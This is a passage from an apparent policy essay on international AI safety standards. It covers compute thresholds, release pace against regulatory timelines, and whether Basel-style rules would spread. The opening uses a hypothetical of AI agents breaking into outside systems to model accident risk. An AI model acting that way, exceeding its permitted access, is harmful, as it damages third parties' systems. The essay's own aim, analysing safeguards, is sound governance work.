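Partial compliance works well against accidents. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance a year of an agent breaking into an outside system, and safeguards reduce that chance to 0.2%. If no developer adopts safeguards, the expected number of such incidents is 0.2 a year. If nine adopt them, it falls to 0.038, a drop of about 80%.

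Partial adoption of safety standards works badly against deliberate misuse, because a criminal will choose a developer that hasn't adopted them. The only protection is that this developer's model may be less capable. If the model has open weights, restricting sales won't stop the criminal from downloading it. A government can still punish the criminal, require hospitals and banks to strengthen their defences, and refuse to buy systems built on an unsafe model. It can also set rules for data centres, but a criminal with a modest number of chips may not need one.

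A standard would therefore do more good if members focused it on incidents that developers themselves cause, where each additional participant reduces the risk. Rules against misuse would need nearly every developer to take part, or would have to rely on compliant developers' lead over open models.

### Agreeing what to measure

Governments could copy the capital ratio because it came with a number, which AI rules rarely include. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing AI, most of which name a type of test without saying what result would count as a failure. Only two, one in the EU and one in Britain, call for testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is arguably the most relevant question about biological weapons.

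The nearest thing to a shared number is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in operations. Even this varies widely.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold in operations | A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 (as an example) | 10²⁴ | Needs a licence |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| South Korea's decree | 10²⁶, plus two further conditions | Not covered |
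| California's law | 10²⁶ | Not covered |

The developer of this model would have to test it for serious risks in Europe but would fall outside the special rules in South Korea. Governments could agree on one threshold fairly easily, since they would only have to settle on a number. But computation is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Better training methods can make a smaller model more capable, so any fixed threshold will gradually miss more of the models that pose serious risks.

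### Seven years and 82 days

Standards have to keep up with the models they cover. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and new versions on 5 August 2025, 24 November 2025, 5 February 2026 and, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, 16 April 2026. The releases were 70 to 111 days apart, with an average gap of 82 days. By 12 June 2026, 57 days after the last of these releases, customers were using a more powerful model, Fable 5. The following table compares this pace with that of several rules.

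| Process | Time taken | New models at one every 82 days |
|---|---|---|
| FSB practices for AI in finance, draft to final text (June to October 2026) | 127 days | 1 or 2 |
| Crypto-asset standard, first draft to final text (June 2021 to December 2022) | 18 months | About 7 |
| Final part of Basel III, agreement to deadline (December 2017 to January 2023) | 5 years | About 23 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement powers over models (April 2021 to August 2026) | 5 years 3 months | About 23 |
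| Final part of Basel III, agreement to application in the EU (December 2017 to January 2025) | 7 years | About 31 |

These figures count only one company's models, and some of its releases were small improvements. Still, a test that was hard for a model in December 2017 would have been useless long before January 2025. Even the Basel Committee's normal comment period of 90 days is longer than the average gap between releases.

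A standard for frontier AI would have to separate its lasting duties from technical details that go out of date quickly. The duties to test a model before release, protect its weights and report incidents could stay the same for years, and countries could put them into law once. The tests and pass marks would go into an annex that a technical group revised every few months. National laws would refer to the current annex, so parliaments would not have to vote on each revision.

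Shipping offers a precedent for updating standards. Under the main convention on safety at sea, technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests another approach, with adjustable buffers for frontier AI modeled on those that bank regulators introduced after 2008.

The standard would also need a default for models that the tests no longer measure properly. The Basel rules give Bitcoin their harshest risk weight. Similarly, the standard could treat a model that got nearly every question on a test right as dangerous until a harder test was ready. Developers would then have a reason to help write harder tests.

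Automatic updates would be awkward for countries outside the body because they would be agreeing in advance to changes made without them. Some constitutions may not allow this. The body would have to consult non-members while the technical group was working, through observers in the group, because a draft published for comment could be out of date by the deadline.

### The case for expecting the standards to spread

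The best argument that AI safety standards would spread is that the Basel rules did so without a treaty or much consultation. Officials preferred adopting a finished text from a respected source to writing their own. AI officials are in a similar position. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions already have something in all four areas, and Illinois followed California within ten months. A shared rule would also give small countries more bargaining power. An incident standard could fit on a few pages and would cost a poor country little. With so few developers, companies might also prefer one reporting form to fifty.

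Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all have AI bills before their legislatures, so the argument that standards would spread beyond the members can be tested there. If an international body published a common form for reporting incidents and the four countries still wrote four different ones, the argument would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if developers kept reporting promptly only to governments that can fine them.

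### The case against

The best argument against transfer is that adoption would change too little. A Basel rule affects what a country's own banks do, but a testing rule in Ghana would not affect a developer in California unless Ghana's market were large enough to matter or the US government cooperated. The lenders and investors who pushed countries towards Basel have shown no comparable interest in AI rules. Jones's cases suggest that officials apply a foreign rule when somebody at home gains from it, and perhaps nobody would gain from an AI testing rule. Such a rule would be easy to adopt and just as easy to ignore, so mock compliance is likely. The two countries whose rules matter most are also rivals, and the tests would need constant revision.

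This argument would be considerably weaker if even one country with a small market and no developer of its own used a shared standard to get a developer to fix a model, delay it or warn of an incident in time to act. It would also be weaker if the United States and China both accepted a common duty, or if a test standard stayed useful through four or five model releases. The EU's investigations will show less, because the EU is a large market. If the Commission wins, Ghana may still be unable to influence developers, but if the Commission loses, smaller countries will probably not try.

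Incident reporting standards seem more likely to spread beyond the members than limits on model capabilities, because reporting is simple and useful even to a country acting alone. Capability limits depend on tests that nobody has settled and on the consent of the countries where the developers are based.
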